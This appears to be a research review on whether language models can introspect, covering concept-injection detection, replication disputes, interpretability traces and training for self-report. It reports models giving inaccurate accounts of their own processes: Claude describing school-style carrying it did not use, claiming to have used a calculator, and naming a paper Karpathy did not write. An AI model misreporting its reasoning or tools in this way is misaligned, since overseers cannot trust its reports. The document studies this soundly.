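A model could name an injected concept through what Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, in which a correct report does not depend on the state it describes. Causal bypassing is a less convincing explanation for detection, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection, so something in the model has to link the two. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against causal bypassing.

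A bias towards "yes" would still be a bypass, so the controls for it matter. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the injection off before asking the question, which prevents it from acting directly on the answer, though its stored traces still can. The size alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined would pass this test, because it does respond to the altered state. Researchers have to trace the route through the model to tell such an alarm from something richer.

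### Inside the models

When asked plainly whether it detected an injected thought, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones. The probability rose to only 0.8% without an injection, but to 39.9% with one. If the document had just made the model more likely to claim introspection, both figures should have risen substantially.

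They also used the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream at an inner layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. The difference between injected and normal trials appeared around layer 48 of 64. By about layer 60 the model strongly favoured "yes" after an injection, but the signal dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and late fall in both of their models on trials where the models denied any injection, so a model's inner layers can carry information that its denial leaves out.

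The effect of the prompt is inconsistent, however. The 32B model reached its best accuracy, 84%, when it was asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and the added document was meaningless Latin filler. A model could answer that question from the ordinary effect of the concept, without detecting any interference. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, mostly because the model claimed an injection on 97% of trials without one.

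*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of how detection works. In Gemma 3 27B, the paper identifies "gate features" that promote the answer "no" and are most active when nothing is injected. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of weak "evidence carriers", each of which becomes more active as an injection pushes the activations further in a direction it responds to. Together they suppress the gate features, so the model can report an injection instead of giving its default "no".

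The team tested this by changing the gates' values. Returning the top gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from about 40% to 10%. Setting them to the values they have during an injection, when there was none, made the model report one up to 25% of the time. When the team wrote the "yes" for the model and asked only for the concept, resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 58% to 46%. This agrees with the evidence that detection and naming are largely separate. Some evidence carriers are specific to a subject, such as geology for "granite", but they converge on the same gates, so information about the content can exist upstream and have little effect on whether the model says "yes".

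The circuit depends a good deal on post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, and its main gate showed the pattern only weakly. To find the stage responsible, the team tested published checkpoints of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B. After training on example answers, it reported injections less often when they were present than when they were absent. It could first distinguish trials with an injection from those without after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Shuffling which answer counted as better removed almost all of the effect, but the training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies trained refusals raised detection from 11% to 64%, and false positives from 0% to 7%.

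This rules out the simplest alternatives, including an alarm that responds only to the size of the injected vector, but it doesn't show that Gemma represents the disturbance as a fact about itself. A large set of detectors that switches off a default denial could still be doing anomaly detection as Singh and colleagues describe it. The default denial also explains why a "no" carries so little information, because the model answers "no" unless enough evidence accumulates to stop it.

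### Why the replications disagree

Different groups have reported very different results for the same or related models.

| Model | Study | Reports after an injection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Singh and colleagues | 36% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4% to 32%, by layer | 0 in 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B | Singh and colleagues | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | about 39% | 0% |
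| Qwen2.5-72B | Singh and colleagues | 0% | 0% |

Much of the 8-billion-parameter model's apparent success in the table comes from a general tendency to claim an injection, and subtracting its false positives leaves 16 percentage points. Its score also doesn't require it to name the concept. The table therefore doesn't show that it is at least as introspective as the 405-billion-parameter model. By Lindsey's stricter standard, the larger model's best result would fall from 32% to 13%.

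Results also depend on injection strength. Lederman and Mahowald left garbled and off-topic answers out of their rates, and for Llama they kept only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. Detection was much weaker at the lower strengths they excluded, so a researcher who tried only those could reasonably conclude that the 405B model had little or no such ability.

Prompts probably explain much of the rest. Singh and colleagues had Gemma begin its answer with a number, while the other team asked an open question. In a separate test, that team found that a rigid answer format suppressed Gemma's detection. The two groups also injected at very different layers. For Qwen2.5-72B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 55% accuracy with a plain prompt, where chance is 50%. Accuracy rose to between 79% and 94% when they added any of their documents, including one about balcony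 gardening. A detection rate means almost nothing unless it is reported with the prompt and the false-positive rate.

In a review for the research organisation Eleos AI, published on 4 December 2026, Shiller reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how the accuracy of models' answers relates to their tendency to deny having mental states, and tested how much various explanations without introspection could account for. He concluded that such factors "generally undermine the case for LLM introspection".

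That verdict rests partly on an assumption Shiller states openly, that we shouldn't presume current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who thought it likely could accept the same results and be less discouraged by them. Shiller also thinks a definitive answer is out of reach for now. Anyone can send a gaslight prompt to a current Claude model, but only Anthropic can supply the injections to compare it with.

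## Self-reports about ordinary workings, and training models to report accurately

In ordinary use, people ask a model how it reached an answer, what it knows or how it tends to behave. Because nobody has injected anything into the model, researchers who want to check its reply must first work out what happened inside it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They followed which features activated which others and found two parallel routes to the answer.

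One route estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other route uses only the last digits. Its feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table and promotes numbers ending in 5. Of these, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two routes together give 95 without either one carrying a 1.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught at school and it gives 95, so a reader checking the explanation would find nothing wrong with it. The researchers also traced the sum in this conversation and found that the model had used the same features as before. The last-digit feature also helps the model predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and replacing it with a 9 + 9 feature changed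 the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training favoured whatever circuit produced correct sums, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, which describe carrying the 1.

This is one sum in one model, and the tracing method captures only part of the computation. Some of the model's accounts match what it did. When it wrote out its steps for the square root of 0.64, it really had used the square root of 64. But for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

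"I don't know" is also a self-report. It depends on whether the model recognises a name, which is only a rough guide to whether it can answer correctly. In conversations, features that promote declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the familiarity features for Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport. The model can also give a wrong answer without this intervention, when a name is familiar but the fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave a famous one that he did not write.

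### Describing a learned habit

Models do better at describing some habits they have learned. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the chosen answer was always the riskier one. The examples never described this pattern, but the model later described itself as risk-seeking.

The fine-tuning may have given the model a bolder character, which then affected both its choices and its self-descriptions, much as the clamp put the bridge into both recipes and claims about identity. That explanation fits another 2025 experiment less well. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose between homes, between loans, and so on, using randomly generated weights for each attribute, so one model might have to value natural light far more than quiet. The models could then report the weights with some accuracy, and they would not have learned them from common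 sense about what people want in a home.

Neither result shows how a model finds the answer. The model might draw directly on what the training changed, or it might work out what it would choose in a few cases and describe the pattern, as an outsider could after watching enough of its choices.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by fine-tuning models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on the first one's actual behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, and it still predicted well after the researchers deliberately changed that behaviour. The method worked only on simple tasks.

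In 2025 Song and colleagues argued that similarity could produce such an advantage. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so an answer based on its general knowledge and habits will fit it best, even if it has not examined itself. A fair test therefore compares the model with a near-copy. They tested 21 open-weight models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's real preferences can be measured from the probabilities it gives to sentences. Once they allowed for similarity, they found no sign that a model's answers about language gave special information about its own probabilities.

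The two studies don't contradict each other outright, since Binder's models were trained to predict their own behaviour and Song's were not. But comparing a model with a quite different one cannot rule out similarity as the explanation. The altered models don't rule it out either, because a model is still most similar to itself after its behaviour has changed.

The disagreement is partly about what to call introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they reject the description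 as an imitation of human writers.

They accept a report about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro described its recent responses as consistent and unadventurous, and estimated that its temperature was "relatively low". The temperature had affected the text, which in turn had affected the estimate. At a high temperature, the same prompt did not produce an accurate report.

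Song and colleagues object that anyone could read the same text and make the same estimate. In a second paper from 2025, they require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The temperature report fails this test and also Lindsey's requirement that a model not work out its state from its own output.

The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited computing power and full access to a model could in principle work out anything about it. Plunkett's models arguably meet the stricter definition, since an outsider must observe many choices to estimate the weights, while a model can report them in one answer. The lighter definition is enough for someone who just wants to know the temperature, but someone who hopes to avoid the work of inspecting a model needs the stricter one.

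### Which states a model can report

Anthropic's J-space study of July 2026 looks for the internal states that a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the researchers found them. A small nudge to the residual stream at one layer alters the final residual stream, both at that token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final stream changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the team computed

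J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

over token positions and a thousand prompts. The Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept there, and averaging leaves the effects that hold in general. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The logit lens does the same without the multiplication, so it works less well in earlier layers.

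The method, called the J-lens, gives every token its own direction at each layer. The J-space contains the activations that can be built by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. *J-Space* (2026) includes a small demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, using a sentence about "the animal that spins webs". The J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

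To test whether reports depend on the J-space, the Anthropic team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When the team replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then made concept vectors with Lindsey's recipe and split each into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder outside it. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% effect disappeared when the team kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

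The same split appeared when the team injected concepts and asked the model to name the thought. This result is evidence about how the model names a thought, more than about whether it detects one. When the team injected nothing but wrote, as the model's own words, that it had detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question.

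A model can also use information correctly while reporting it wrongly. In an experiment summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude read a Spanish passage while researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. It then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

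Asking a model a question can change the internal state it reports on. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage set in the past without "past" appearing in the lens, but the word appeared when the researchers first asked when the events took place. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the label was present before the question.

These results may explain the addition case. While a Claude model works through (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in order, and the model might be able to report such intermediate results. The lookup of last digits happens within a single addition and has no obvious word, so it may never enter the J-space. This explanation is a guess that combines studies of different models.

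In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the method finds reportability because that is what it looks for. The J-lens selects directions by their effect on what the model will write, so one would expect them to affect its reports, as Anthropic acknowledges in its paper. The objection also weakens the comparison between 59% and 5%, because the method puts whatever has little general connection to words into "the rest".

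It does less to weaken the evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the model's answer about the number of legs on the web-spinning animal from 8 to 6. But this influence is incomplete. *J-Space* reports a wider test of whether one swap would carry over to different questions, in which the model gave the appropriate new answer in only 76 of 192 trials.

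Hoel also cites early tests on open-weight models that did not show the sharp division between layers seen in Sonnet 4.5, though he doesn't rely heavily on them. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the study's findings on an open-weight Qwen model. He found a weak but positive effect for verbal reports.

Hoel mainly criticizes the suggestion that the J-space brings Claude closer to consciousness. Anthropic says the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences. One of the experiments is also a reason for caution about Claude's descriptions of its inner life. When researchers suppressed the J-space while Claude described what it is like to be itself, the text became flatter and more mechanical. The same happened when Claude described another person's experience in an imagined scene, so the livelier style does not depend on anything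 specific to Claude's own state.

### Training on questions with known answers

In 2023 Perez and Long proposed training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, while limiting training that favours particular claims. They hoped the skill would carry over to questions nobody can check, including whether a model has morally significant states. Concept injection is a convenient source of checkable questions.

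In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Fonseca Rivera trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report briefly injected concepts, raising its success rate from 0.4% to 85%. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa extended the approach to seven models, training them on 500 concepts and testing them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. Gemma 2 9B detected fewer injections (90.8%) but named the concept correctly more often (78.2%). Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

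The trained ability is narrow. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made vectors for the same kinds of concepts by other methods and measured their cosine similarity to the vectors used in training, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Gemma detected at least 64% of the vectors from methods with a similarity of about 0.7 or more, but at most 9% of those from methods with a similarity below 0.3. It had learned to recognise one family of directions, so its failure to report any other kind of disturbance would be weak evidence that none was present.

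Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it either. Researchers' attempts to steer Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions succeeded 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% after it. The full training also cut Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%, though a slightly weakened version of the training did less harm.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) avoided yes-bias by injecting a concept into one of ten sentences and asking the model which one. Training raised the average accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters from 9.6% to 60.6%, where chance is 10%. They then asked the model which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a question it had not been trained on. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they present as generalisation.

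Chance on that task is 50%, so the trained model did only slightly better than guessing on average. The 52.2% comes from a different version of the training, which also taught the model to name the concept. The version that reached 60.6% on the first task scored 47.8% on the second. There is some sign of transfer, since both versions reached 100% at their best layer and strength, compared with 49.9% for the untrained model. But both tasks ask about injected vectors, and learning to locate one may not make a model better at explaining how it adds numbers.

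Plunkett and colleagues' results are more encouraging about models' reports on their ordinary workings. They trained their models to describe how much weight they gave to different factors in some decisions, and the models became better at describing how they made other kinds of decisions, including some that the fine-tuning had not taught them to make. This is closer to what Perez and Long had in mind. The models may have become better at detecting what drives their choices, or better at predicting their choices and summarising them.

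### When training supplies the answer

Developers also train models on what to say about themselves, which can make those statements worthless as evidence. Suppose a model would deny being in some state 20% of the time when it is in that state and 80% of the time when it isn't. For someone who starts with even odds, a denial lowers the probability of the state to 20%. If the developer then trains the model always to deny the state, a denial is equally likely in both cases, so the probability stays at 50%, though the denial may still be true. Training the model always to claim the state has the same effect.

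Training a model on what it says can also change how it behaves. Anthropic trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, without training its behaviour in the task. The model then behaved dishonestly less often, and representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space during the tasks. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement. If such a model says that it cares about honesty, the training produced that statement, but it also produced changes that the statement could accurately describe. Readers can't infer those changes from the statement alone, because a model that had learned only the words would write the same thing.

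In a better kind of training, the correct answer depends on the model's state, as it does in the injection studies. If Anthropic taught Claude to say that it adds by combining a rough estimate with a table of last digits, Claude would be right about 36 + 59 but would probably say the same about sums it had done another way. To teach Claude to report its method, Anthropic would need examples of sums solved by different methods, each labelled with the method Claude actually used. Researchers would have to find those labels by tracing the computation, as they did for 36 + 59.
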